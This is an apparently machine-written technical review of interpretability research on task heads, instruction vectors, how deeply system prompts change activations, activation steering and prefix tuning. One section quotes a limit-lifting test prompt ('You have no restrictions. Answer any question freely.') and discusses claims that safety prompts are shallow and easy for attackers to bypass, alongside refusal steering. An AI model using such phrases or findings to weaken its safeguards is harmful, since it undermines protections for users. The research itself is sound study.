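Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did find one using a different method. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they converted each head's output at the last position directly into scores over the vocabulary, then selected heads by the meaning of the ten highest-scoring tokens. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "cities" and "towns" after "The capital city of Japan is", and much the same words after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". For questions about who makes a product, the same head gave "companies". They call such heads lexical task heads.

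A head counted as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens was on a list of words describing the task. It counted for a style of prompt if it met this test on at least 10% of prompts in that style. The study covered 17 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, translation into three languages, and the sports that athletes play. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads counted for both instructions and examples.

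The 10% threshold is lenient, and when the prompt gives instructions, a head could meet it just by copying the word "city". Prompts that give examples don't contain that word, so with those prompts, the heads found in both styles must get it from the pattern in the pairs. The model often used different heads for unrelated tasks, which also makes it unlikely that the threshold admitted heads indiscriminately.

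To test whether the lexical task heads matter, Yang and colleagues ran the model on a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which does not specify a task. They replaced the heads' outputs with scaled averages from either instruction prompts or example prompts. Averaging over many countries removes any particular answer, such as "Tokyo". Both sources raised accuracy by similar amounts, while averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads and receiving prompts were the same for both sources, so the test supports a shared representation in the strict sense for these two ways of prompting.

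The patch recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. At the lower end, most of the performance must depend on something else. Function vectors are one candidate, since the top 20 function-vector heads overlap little with the lexical task heads. This small overlap also explains how Yang and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues can both be right. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of the answer, averaged over tasks, while Yang and colleagues chose heads for each task by the words they produce.

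Other work confirms that the selection method affects which heads are identified. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their output on a task differs from their average output on ordinary text. In one comparison, only 2 of 10 heads matched those chosen by Todd and colleagues' method.

Lexical task heads also help explain why one wording of a request works and another fails. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. Yang and colleagues repaired some failed prompts by patching in the heads' average outputs from successful prompts and scaling them up. As they increased the scaling, more of the heads that look up facts produced the right answer. For 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active lexical task heads as the prompt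 gained examples.

Some failures came from a competing task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the middle pair could link a product to either its maker or its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". On ambiguous prompts like this one, heads for the country task were more active than on clear prompts, and heads for the producer task were less active.

The 17 tasks have one-word answers and are easier to name than many of the instructions in a system prompt. Yang and colleagues also tried a longer task, amplifying the heads that produced the word "Python" while the model worked on JavaScript problems. The model switched to Python 90% of the time when the amplification was moderate, but repeated "Python Python" when it was too strong.

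### Is an instruction a direction?

A steering vector is a single direction added to the activations, so it can fully imitate an instruction only if the instruction's effect is close to adding such a direction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) examined this on eight tasks in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Some tasks came in pairs that used the same questions with different instructions. For example, the model might have to give an animal's usual colour under one instruction and say whether it can fly under the other.

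In one experiment, researchers saved the activations at the last token of the instruction, which was always a full stop or a colon, and patched them into a filler token placed before the question in a run without the instruction. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking, so some of the task information must already be at that punctuation mark before the model reads the question. Examples seem to work differently. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors taken from examples tend to work only if they come from key tokens such as the colon just before an answer.

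By one test, the instruction vectors are linear. A linear probe, a simple classifier that separates groups of activations with flat boundaries, identified the task from the vector more than 98% of the time. It worked across 200 paraphrases of an instruction and in both tuned and untuned models.

The vectors' effects, however, did not add up. Patching at two layers together improved the answer's rank by more than the sum of what each patch achieved alone:

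effect(layers *i* and *j* together) > effect(layer *i*) + effect(layer *j*)

For the question about flying, layers 3 and 7 formed one such pair. The main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, exaggerates this pattern because moving from 100th to 10th place gains 0.09, while moving from 10th to first gains 0.9. Two equally strong effects could therefore look superadditive. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found the pattern in the raw score the model gives the answer, which does not have this problem.

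The set-up may also contribute. After a patch at layer 3, the next few layers at that position cannot retrieve the instruction because it is no longer in the text, and a second patch at layer 7 may restore the missing information.

In the 1-billion-parameter models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads passed information from the instruction's last token to the answer. Most instructions activated nearly the same heads in the first layers, but in later layers the active heads depended on the task. They conclude that the vectors act as "circuit selectors" that determine which route the model uses to process the question. If so, a probe can detect an instruction as a direction even though adding that direction at one layer reproduces only part of the instruction's effect. It would also mean that patching one layer at a time can underestimate a layer that matters mainly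 in combination with another.

### How many layers a system prompt changes

These studies used short instructions for small tasks. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured the effect of typical system prompts on 17 models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 100 general queries, once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 prompts, and compared the activations layer by layer.

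Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one layer's activations without the system prompt, with a row for each token, and let Y be the same table with the prompt. The method first subtracts from every row the average of all rows, giving the centred tables X̄ and Ȳ. Then

CKA = ‖ȲᵀX̄‖² / (‖X̄ᵀX̄‖ × ‖ȲᵀȲ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent description is that CKA takes the dot product of every pair of tokens within each run, and then computes the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists. It is 1 if the tokens stand in the same relations to one another in both runs, even if the whole set has been rotated or rescaled.

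Usama and Chang count a layer as changed if its average CKA over the 100 queries falls below 0.95. A prompt's penetration depth is the share of layers that it changes. The averages below are for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | One of its four prompts | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
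| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Length does not explain the order, since safety prompts were slightly longer than persona prompts on average. The gap between persona and safety prompts persisted in large models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. Models also differed widely, with the share of layers changed, averaged over all prompts, ranging from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

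Usama and Chang then compared three restrictive safety prompts with a permissive one, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." They plotted CKA against layer for each kind, and the two curves had an average correlation of 0.997. They conclude that restrictive and permissive instructions use the same pathways, and that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. They think this explains why attackers so often get past safety prompts.

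### What the similarity score misses

The conclusion about safety prompts depends on reading a high CKA as a sign that little has changed. But one important kind of change has no effect on CKA at all. Suppose a system prompt has exactly the effect of a steering vector and adds the same vector v to the activation of every token. Writing **1** for a column of ones, and mean(X) for the average row:

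Y = X + **1**vᵀ, so mean(Y) = mean(X) + v

Ȳ = (X + **1**vᵀ) − **1**(mean(X) + v)ᵀ = X̄, so CKA = ‖X̄ᵀX̄‖² / (‖X̄ᵀX̄‖ × ‖X̄ᵀX̄‖) = 1

Subtracting the average activation across tokens removes any shift v that is added to every token, however large v is. For example, if two tokens have activations of 1 and 3, subtracting their average gives −1 and 1. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 13, and subtracting the new average gives −1 and 1 again. A penetration depth of 7.3% therefore does not rule out that safety prompts shift every token in a common direction, which is how steering vectors change behaviour.

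The paper's own probing results are consistent with such a shift. Usama and Chang subtracted the activations without a system prompt from those with one, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict from the difference which of the five categories the prompt belonged to. Accuracy averaged 97.8% across the 14 smaller models and never fell below 85% at any layer, compared with 21% for guessing. Safety prompts therefore change the activations in a consistent way, even in layers that appear unchanged under CKA. The probes cannot show whether these changes affect behaviour. The classifiers may also have learned to recognise the 19 individual prompts instead of the categories, since the paper does not describe holding out whole prompts for testing.

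The 0.997 match between restrictive and permissive prompts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a CKA profile records how much each layer changes but not the direction of the change. Usama and Chang prove that for a small change E, the first-order terms cancel and the drop in CKA depends on the square of E, so reversing the change to −E has almost the same effect on the score. If one prompt pushed a model towards refusing and another pushed it equally hard towards complying, their profiles would be nearly identical.

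The choice of queries may also have made safety prompts look weak. Usama and Chang describe the 100 queries as covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following, and do not mention harmful requests. An instruction to refuse help with hacking changes little in an answer about geography, whereas an instruction to write in iambic pentameter changes every answer. The safety average also includes the permissive prompt as one of its four prompts. A fairer test would repeat the measurement on requests that a safety prompt should lead the model to refuse.

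To check that the layers with low CKA matter for behaviour, the researchers patched in activations from runs without a system prompt, first at the five most changed layers and then at the five least changed. Patching the most changed layers altered the output more in 16 of the 17 models, by a wide margin in the three largest. But the test used only 10 queries, all requests for Python code, and measured the fraction of output lines that looked like code. The results support the claim that CKA locates layers that matter for format, but the test did not measure refusals.

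The threshold of 0.95 is safer than these other choices, though the paper misstates its margin. When Usama and Chang compared runs under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is therefore about 16 standard deviations below that average ((0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003), not the roughly 300 the paper reports. That gap is still far beyond ordinary noise, and the ranking of the models barely changed when the researchers moved the threshold between 0.90 and 0.99.

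Usama and Chang predict that steering would change more layers, as measured by CKA, than any wording of a system prompt, but they did not test this. The prediction must fail at the layer where an experimenter adds the same vector to every token, because CKA ignores a uniform shift and stays at exactly 1. CKA could still fall below 1 at later layers, since attention and the feedforward networks can turn the uniform shift into one that differs between tokens.

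## How activation steering finds and adds a direction

The simplest form of activation steering deliberately makes such a uniform shift. The hard part is finding a vector that changes the intended behaviour and little else.

### Finding a vector by subtraction

The most common recipe is the difference in means. For short answers, it goes as follows:

1. Collect examples with the behaviour and matching examples without it, such as the same questions with and without "Answer briefly".
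2. Run the model on all of them and record the activation at one layer and one position.
3. Average the activations in each group and subtract the "without" average from the "with" average. The result is the steering vector z.
4. While the model answers a new question, replace the activation h at that layer with h + αz, where α is the strength.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two questions give activations of (2, 0) and (4, 2) with the instruction, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) without it. The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so

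z = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

At a strength of 1.5, steering adds (3, 0), and an activation of (1, 2) becomes (4, 2).

The instruction moved the first question's activation by (2, −2) and the second's by (2, 2). The second number cancelled in the average because the instruction moved it in opposite directions for the two questions. Any other consistent difference between the two groups would have remained in the average. For example, if every brief example were about cookery and every long one about law, the vector would push the model towards cookery as well as brevity. Dunefsky and Cohan's *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs* gives this risk of spurious correlations as a drawback of large sets of contrasting examples.

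The average also doesn't show how well the pairs agree. Here each pair's difference is at 45 degrees to z, a cosine similarity of 0.71. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the pairs' differences point in similar directions and when activations with the behaviour are well separated from those without it.

### Origins

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) credits steering vectors and related ideas to Turner et al., Zou et al. and Liu et al. Turner et al. introduced activation addition in 2023. They took a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations near the start of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. The method required no training and no data beyond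 the pair of prompts.

A direction computed from a single pair of prompts also picks up the quirks of their wording. To reduce this effect, Rimsky and colleagues (also cited as Panickssery and colleagues) averaged over many pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question, once with an answer that showed the behaviour and once with an answer that did not. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in both versions and added the average difference at every position after the user's prompt.

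Zou and colleagues named the wider field representation engineering. It covers reading a model's internal states, for instance to detect dishonesty, as well as changing them.

### Layer, position and strength

Turner and colleagues tested a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, an older 48-layer model. It worked at the first layer, worked best at the sixth, and became less effective after that. At the best layer, more than 90% of outputs were about weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. Other studies often find that the middle layers work best. A likely reason is that activations in the first layers mostly reflect individual tokens, while few layers remain to act on a vector added near the end. Todd and colleagues' function vectors also lost most of their effect in late layers.

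The experimenter chooses which token positions to record activations from and which to add the vector to. Many record at the last token of the input, because the model has by then processed everything that affects the first word of its answer. A vector added only near the start of the prompt can affect the answer only through attention, as an instruction does. Adding the vector at every position changes the activations for each new word directly, so its influence does not depend on attention to earlier positions.

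In the worked example, a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the instruction onto the average activation with it. If the strength is too low, the most probable next word usually stays the same and the text barely changes. If it is too high, the activation falls outside the range the later layers were trained on. A strength of 5 would turn (1, 2) into (11, 2), although no example had a first number above 4. The model may then repeat itself or write nonsense. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warns that steering tends to make models perform worse, often much worse, and that many studies either do not measure this or underestimate it.

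Steering strengths from different studies are comparable only if the vectors have the same length. If one researcher rescales (2, 0) to (1, 0), a strength of 3 gives the same push as a strength of 1.5 with the original vector. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection of steering results for Qwen3-8B, avoids this problem by measuring each push against the typical length of the activations at that layer. It starts at 1.25 times that length and retries at 1.0, 0.75 and then 0.5 if the reply is incoherent. Changing only how prompts were grouped for processing, which should affect nothing but rounding errors, changed about a third of the replies under strong pushes. Strong steering can evidently make a model so sensitive to small numerical differences that a single run is poor evidence.

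Adding the direction takes little memory. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimates that in a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of context, a vector adds about 0.02% to the memory that holds keys and values, and a 100-token prompt adds about 2.5%. Wu argues that because the prompt also adds little, low memory use is a weak reason to prefer steering.

### Other sources of vectors

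The difference in means never checks what the vector does to the output. Stolfo and colleagues found this out when their vector for leaving out a word made the word more likely. The alternative is to train the vector on outputs. The researcher keeps the weights fixed and adjusts z by gradient descent until the model gives high probability to the wanted responses y for questions x:

minimise over z: −Σ log P(y | x, with z added)

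Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on a single example, and the vectors still affected safety-relevant behaviour in several models. Wu describes training vectors on preferences between responses. This method matched the standard objective at suppressing concepts in Google's Gemma-2 models and beat it in the larger Gemma-3 models.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that trained vectors steer better than differences in means and damage text quality less. This is to be expected, since the training objective directly rewards the wanted output. But it rewards any vector that produces that output, even one that does so through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

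A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, each with its own direction, without being given a target behaviour. To steer a behaviour, a researcher looks for a feature that is active when it occurs and adds that feature's direction. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this procedure for refusal. Making the dictionary doesn't require contrasting examples, but someone has to work out what each feature means.

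Steering with single neurons requires no training. A neuron is one of the intermediate values in a layer's feedforward network. When it is active, it adds its value times one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a steering vector that the context activates. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, chose neurons by the passages that activated them most and by what they contributed to the output. Adding the chosen neurons' vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

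Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and their vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In the same month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finding neurons to be sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

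A neuron's effect under steering can differ from its normal role. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus in one reply. The pushes were at least half as long as the whole activation, so the smallpox reply does not show that the neuron behind it represents that identity at the levels it reaches in ordinary text.

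### Strength that depends on the current activation

A fixed vector pushes every activation equally, including those that need no push. In the worked example, (1, 2) becomes (4, 2), but (3, 1), which already looks like a brief answer, becomes (6, 1). The alternative is to compute the strength from the activation itself:

h ← h + s(h)u

Here u is a direction of length 1 and s(h) is the strength at that position. With u = (1, 0) and s(h) = 4 − u·h, the first number becomes 4 at every position. For example, (1, 2) gets a push of 3 and (3, 1) gets a push of 1.

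The direction can also depend on the activation. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* adds a vector that is a linear function of the activation, and gives an example where no fixed vector is enough. Swapping two groups of activations shows why a fixed vector can fail. If one group is at −1 and the other at 1, adding 2 moves the first group to 1 but the second to 3. Adding −2h, where h is the activation, swaps them. In the paper's tests on a toy classification task, the more flexible method did better when the required change was complex, but needed more data when the change was easy.

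One well-known case of activation-dependent steering began as an experiment on editing weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it reaches its length limit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score on MATH500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues present this as a language model reading and writing weights directly. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue that the edit is a form of activation steering, because it pushes activations along one fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations.

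The mathematics supports them. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through it. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it, and took the difference between the average activations. Rescaled to length 1, this is a loop direction u. Astra then turned to the matrices whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, and changed each selected column w to

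w − α(u·w)u

With u = (1, 0) and α = 6, a column of (0.5, 2) becomes (−2.5, 2). The neuron used to push slightly towards looping and now pushes five times as hard away from it, while its other effects stay the same. Adding up the changes over all edited neurons gives

change in the residual stream = (v·a)u

where a lists the neurons' current values, and v has one number per neuron, −α(u·w). The term v·a is the strength. It is large when the neurons that promote looping are active and close to zero when they are quiet.

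Astra chose the columns and α by trial and error on mathematics problems. Barry lists these results:

| Neurons edited in layers 15 and 19 | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All | 1 | 33% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| 64 per layer | 6 | 55% |

Each row comes from a fresh batch of problems, so small differences between rows mean little. As a control, Astra tried a random direction, which reached only 12.5%, so disturbing the layers is not enough by itself. At α = 1 the neurons stop writing along the loop direction, and above that they write in the opposite direction.

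Barry then stated the aim as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and barely moves productive tokens. The solution used 8 columns per layer instead of 64 and scored 51.7% on MATH500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. Wang and colleagues also improved on Astra's edit by training the vector that sets the strength.

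The two analyses differ over how much Astra's hand-written texts mattered. Wang and colleagues found that a direction from short synthetic texts was substantially more effective than one from Qwen's own output. In Barry's tests, the direction from synthetic texts did only a little better on MATH500 (51.7% to 47.8%) and slightly worse on a test of instruction following. Barry chose a new v for each direction, which may have made up for a poorer direction.

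A weight edit can also have the same effect as adding a fixed vector. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned a small number of weights in the same Qwen model. The training mostly changed weights that multiply one particular number in each of the first three layers. Each of these numbers stays nearly constant across texts, so changing the weights that multiply it adds a nearly constant vector. Syed added three fixed vectors to the original model and matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those weights. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, Syed's edits scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1%, Syed's about 46%, and a combination of the two 62.2%. Because the gains partly add up, the edits probably correct different parts of the problem.

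*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this link between weights and activations. To a first approximation, a small weight update has the same effect as a change in activations. If a layer's output matrix changes by ΔW, the output shifts by ΔW·a, where a is the matrix's input. This shift usually varies with a, so a fixed steering vector can replace the update only when the shift is nearly the same for every input, as in Syed's case.

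### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering by addition makes most sense if the linear representation hypothesis is true, which says that a trained model represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt takes two specific claims from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The first, composition as addition, is that a model represents several features together by summing their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the feature, or more confidence that it is present.

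A good deal of evidence supports the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Early work on word embeddings found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Linear probes can read many properties from activations, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues showed that these include which instruction a model has received. Braun and colleagues cite work that found directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, where moving along the direction produced more of the behaviour. With the brevity vector from Stolfo and colleagues, answers got steadily shorter as the strength of the vector increased, much as expected if scaling a direction changes the intensity of the behaviour.

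A probe can detect a property that the model never uses. Steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that its activations normally move along that direction. Some features also have more structure than a single line. Hewitt cites work by Engels and colleagues in which the days of the week form a ring. This is a mild exception, because linear methods can still read a ring easily.

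Hewitt's own counterexamples concern ordinary language models and common steering goals, such as producing a response with negative sentiment. He trained vectors by gradient descent to make the desired responses likely, with a KL penalty added to the objective.

In the first experiment, he trained a single vector to steer for four tasks at four strengths, and each strength steered only for its own task. If strength simply scaled a vector's effect, increasing the strength of a negative-sentiment vector should make the response more negative, without switching the model to a different task.

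The second experiment used two vectors, each of which steered well for its own task. Added together, they steered for a third task unrelated to either. If adding vectors combined their effects, the response should have shown both original behaviours. Earlier studies had found it hard to steer for several concepts at once, and Radevski and colleagues' summed vectors met almost none of their combined constraints. Those failures could come from steering too strongly, but that would not explain why Hewitt's summed vector produces coherent behaviour.

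### What a working vector can prove

A steering vector can change a behaviour without being the model's own representation of it, even in a perfectly linear model. Suppose the later layers shorten an answer in proportion to the sum of two numbers in the activation. The instruction "Answer briefly" moves the activation by (2, 0), which raises the sum by 2. Adding (0, 2) has the same effect, and so does adding (5, −3), although no instruction moves the model that way. With 4,096 numbers instead of two, the vectors that have exactly this effect fill a 4,095-dimensional space, and training a vector on the model's outputs can produce any of them.

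Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors contain the model's own features. The study used a sparse autoencoder to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts, covering four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a vector encodes its concept, the matching entry in the autoencoder's dictionary should be among the strongest components. That entry was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The result is evidence against the idea that steering vectors are copies of the features autoencoders find. It is weaker evidence about the model, because an autoencoder learns to decompose whole activations and may handle a steering vector badly, and its entries may not be the model's real features.

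A defender of linearity can question whether Hewitt's results require nonlinear representations. For example, a model might have a direction for each of three behaviours, A, B and C, and show only the behaviour with the highest score. One vector adds 3 to A's score and 2 to C's, so the model produces A. Another adds 3 to B's and 2 to C's, so it produces B. Their sum adds 3 to A's, 3 to B's and 4 to C's, so the model produces C, even though every feature adds exactly as the linearity hypothesis requires.

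A linear model can also explain how different strengths along a single direction produce different behaviours. Suppose that at strength α, behaviour A scores 1 + 2α, behaviour B scores −5 + 4α, and the default behaviour always scores 2. A has the highest score at a strength of 1, and B has the highest at a strength of 4. But this explanation depends on the behaviours competing. Negative sentiment can accompany almost any other behaviour, so in a linear model it should often persist as the strength rises, whereas Hewitt's vector steered for one task at a time.

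The more common reply is that the vectors are unnatural. They were found by using gradient descent to search for these odd properties, much as one can search for tiny changes to a photograph that make an image classifier mislabel it. Such vectors may reveal little about the states a model forms when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt anticipates this reply and sees no reason to call averages of activations or autoencoder entries more natural, since they usually steer less well. He accepts that a formal definition of naturalness might exclude his counterexamples, and invites defenders to supply one.

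They can also fall back on the weaker hypothesis that some features are linear and others are not. Hewitt accepts that his experiments don't rule this out, but he objects to relying on linearity to control or monitor a model, because nobody knows in advance which directions will work as expected.

If a trained vector that steers is not evidence against linearity, because it may exploit a route the model never uses, then it is not evidence for linearity either, and defenders of linearity can no longer cite much of the published success of steering. A direction could be called natural if the model's activations move along it when the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and if undoing that movement removes the behaviour. A difference in means meets the first condition, at least on the examples that produced it. The second condition needs a separate test, which a direction may pass only in part.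 In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on reasoning, resetting the average "think direction" removed less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy.

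## When an added token and an added vector have the same effect

A fixed steering vector is the same at every position, while an extra input token, whether an ordinary word or a trained control token, affects later positions through attention. The calculation inside a single attention head shows how closely their effects can match.

### One extra token in one head

A head first gives each position *j* a weight aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where q is the query at the reading position, kⱼ is the key at position *j*, and d is the number of entries in each. Its output o is the weighted average of the values:

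o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / A, where A = Σ aⱼ

Suppose the developer adds a token with weight a and value v. The top of the fraction grows by av and the bottom by a, so the new output is

(Ao + av) / (A + a) = (1 − λ)o + λv = o + λ(v − o), where λ = a / (A + a)

Here λ is the new token's share of attention. The output moves that fraction of the way from its old value towards v.

Suppose o = (2, 0) and v = (0, 4). If the existing tokens have a total weight of 3 and the new one has a weight of 1, then λ = 0.25 and the output becomes (1.5, 1). At a later position, where the other tokens' weights add up to 9, λ falls to 0.1 and the output is (1.8, 0.4). The new token therefore changes the output by (−0.5, 1) at the first position and by (−0.2, 0.4) at the second. Adding a constant vector of (−0.5, 1) would match the first change but overshoot the second.

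The direction of the change can vary too. With an attention share of 0.25, the token adds (0, 0.5) when the old output is (0, 2) and nothing when it is (0, 4). A constant vector added to the head's output can therefore replace the token only if λ(v − o) is nearly the same at every position that matters.

### Prefix tuning and its limits

Prefix tuning puts extra positions in front of the input, as a prompt does, and sets the activations at those positions, as steering does, using vectors the developer trains separately for each layer. Li and Liang (2021) introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* and used it to make GPT-2 turn tables into sentences, such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into "Starbucks serves coffee." They trained 0.1% as many parameters as the model contains and roughly matched full fine-tuning. When they used a different model to summarize news, the prefix did somewhat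 worse than fine-tuning.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi studied the limits of such prefixes in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). A prefix can reproduce any prompt placed before the content by copying the activations the prompt would produce, so limits on prefixes also apply to prompts and control tokens in that position. A prompt can't reproduce every prefix, because trained vectors can take values that no word has. In LLaMA-7B, trying all 32,000 tokens as one-token prompts gave 24,426 different completions, while varying a single trained embedding gave at least 46,812.

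Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix cannot change a head's relative attention over the content, and can only bias the head's output in a fixed direction. This follows from the formula above. If a head splits its attention 0.6 to 0.4 between two content tokens, a prefix with a share of 0.25 reduces these to 0.45 and 0.3, which is still a ratio of three to two. "Fixed" describes the added term λv, whose direction is the same for every input. The net change, λ(v − o), still depends on the old output o, so the effect is not the same as adding a constant vector. A prefix of several positions could mix their values differently for each input, but in practice each position received a nearly constant share of attention across inputs.

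They illustrated the limit with a one-layer, one-head transformer trained to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. A one-position prefix scored 0%, because descending order requires the head to look at the large digits first. Another small model was trained on equal shares of four tasks: ascending order, descending order, adding one and adding two. A prefix could make this model perform any of the four, with 90% to 98% accuracy.

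Prefixes could also combine known skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix produced "sort, then add one" 93% of the time, but it reached only 1% on counting repeated digits. The number of trained values doesn't explain this failure, because in a four-layer model a small weight update learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with as many trained values scored 0%.

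Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. They treat a prompt as evidence about which pretraining task the model faces. On this view, no prompt is enough for some target tasks, which require changing the model's weights.

### Whether prefixes change attention in deep models

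The claim about relative attention holds for a layer whose content inputs are the same with and without the prefix. That is true of the first layer, but the second layer receives outputs that the prefix has already changed. At position *i* its input is (1 − λᵢ)oᵢ + λᵢv. Leaving out the feedforward network and the residual connection, and writing H for the combined query and key matrices, the second layer's attention score between positions *i* and *j* is, up to a constant scale,

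(1 − λᵢ)(1 − λⱼ) oᵢᵀHoⱼ + (1 − λᵢ)λⱼ oᵢᵀHv + λᵢ(1 − λⱼ) vᵀHoⱼ + λᵢλⱼ vᵀHv

The third term weights content positions differently depending on how well their outputs match v, so a prefix can redirect attention one layer later. Petrov and colleagues derive this result and add that the prefix still does not change H, which fine-tuning can.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that the limit on attention patterns does not explain why prefix tuning does badly in modern models. They compared attention in the final layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without a trained prefix, ignoring the prefix positions and rescaling the rest. The pattern over the real tokens had clearly changed, but this evidence is thin because it comes from one example from each of two datasets. They also report that longer prefixes lowered the CKA similarity between the tuned and original models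 in a middle layer of a Qwen model, from 0.88 with 16 positions to 0.80 with 64. But CKA compares activations, which a prefix can change without changing relative attention. The expansion above is a better reason to accept their point, and it does not contradict the single-layer result.

Their own explanation is that the prefix and the input compete for a fixed amount of attention. If every position gets equal weight, a 32-position prefix takes half of the attention from a 32-token input, which suppresses much of that input's effect. It takes about 3% from a 1,000-token input.

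Wang and colleagues removed the competition by replacing the prefix with a trained module that computes a vector from the current query and adds it to the attention output, leaving o at full strength. This is close to activation steering with a strength and direction that depend on the activation. On questions about dates, with one training example per answer category, Llama-2 scored 71.2% with the module and 21.3% with an ordinary prefix. The module also has a full trained matrix where the prefix has only a short list of values, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from removing the competition.

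### Changing one token to replace another

Adding a constant vector to the head's output doesn't reproduce the effect of an added token, because λ and o vary. A researcher could instead change the activation of a token already in the input. This would change the token's key and value, which would affect later positions through attention, as a prompt does. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) worked out when this exactly reproduces the effect of an added prompt token.

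Return to the first example, and suppose that the last input token, t, accounts for 1 of the existing total weight of 3 and has the value (2, 0). The other tokens have a weight of 2 and the same average value. The prompt token p has a weight of 1 and the value (0, 4), and adding it gives (1.5, 1). To get the same output without p, the changed token has to do the work of both:

- its weight must equal the sum of the two weights, 1 + 1 = 2;
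- its value must equal their weighted average, (1, 2).

The head then outputs (2 × (2, 0) + 2 × (1, 2)) / 4 = (1.5, 1), as before.

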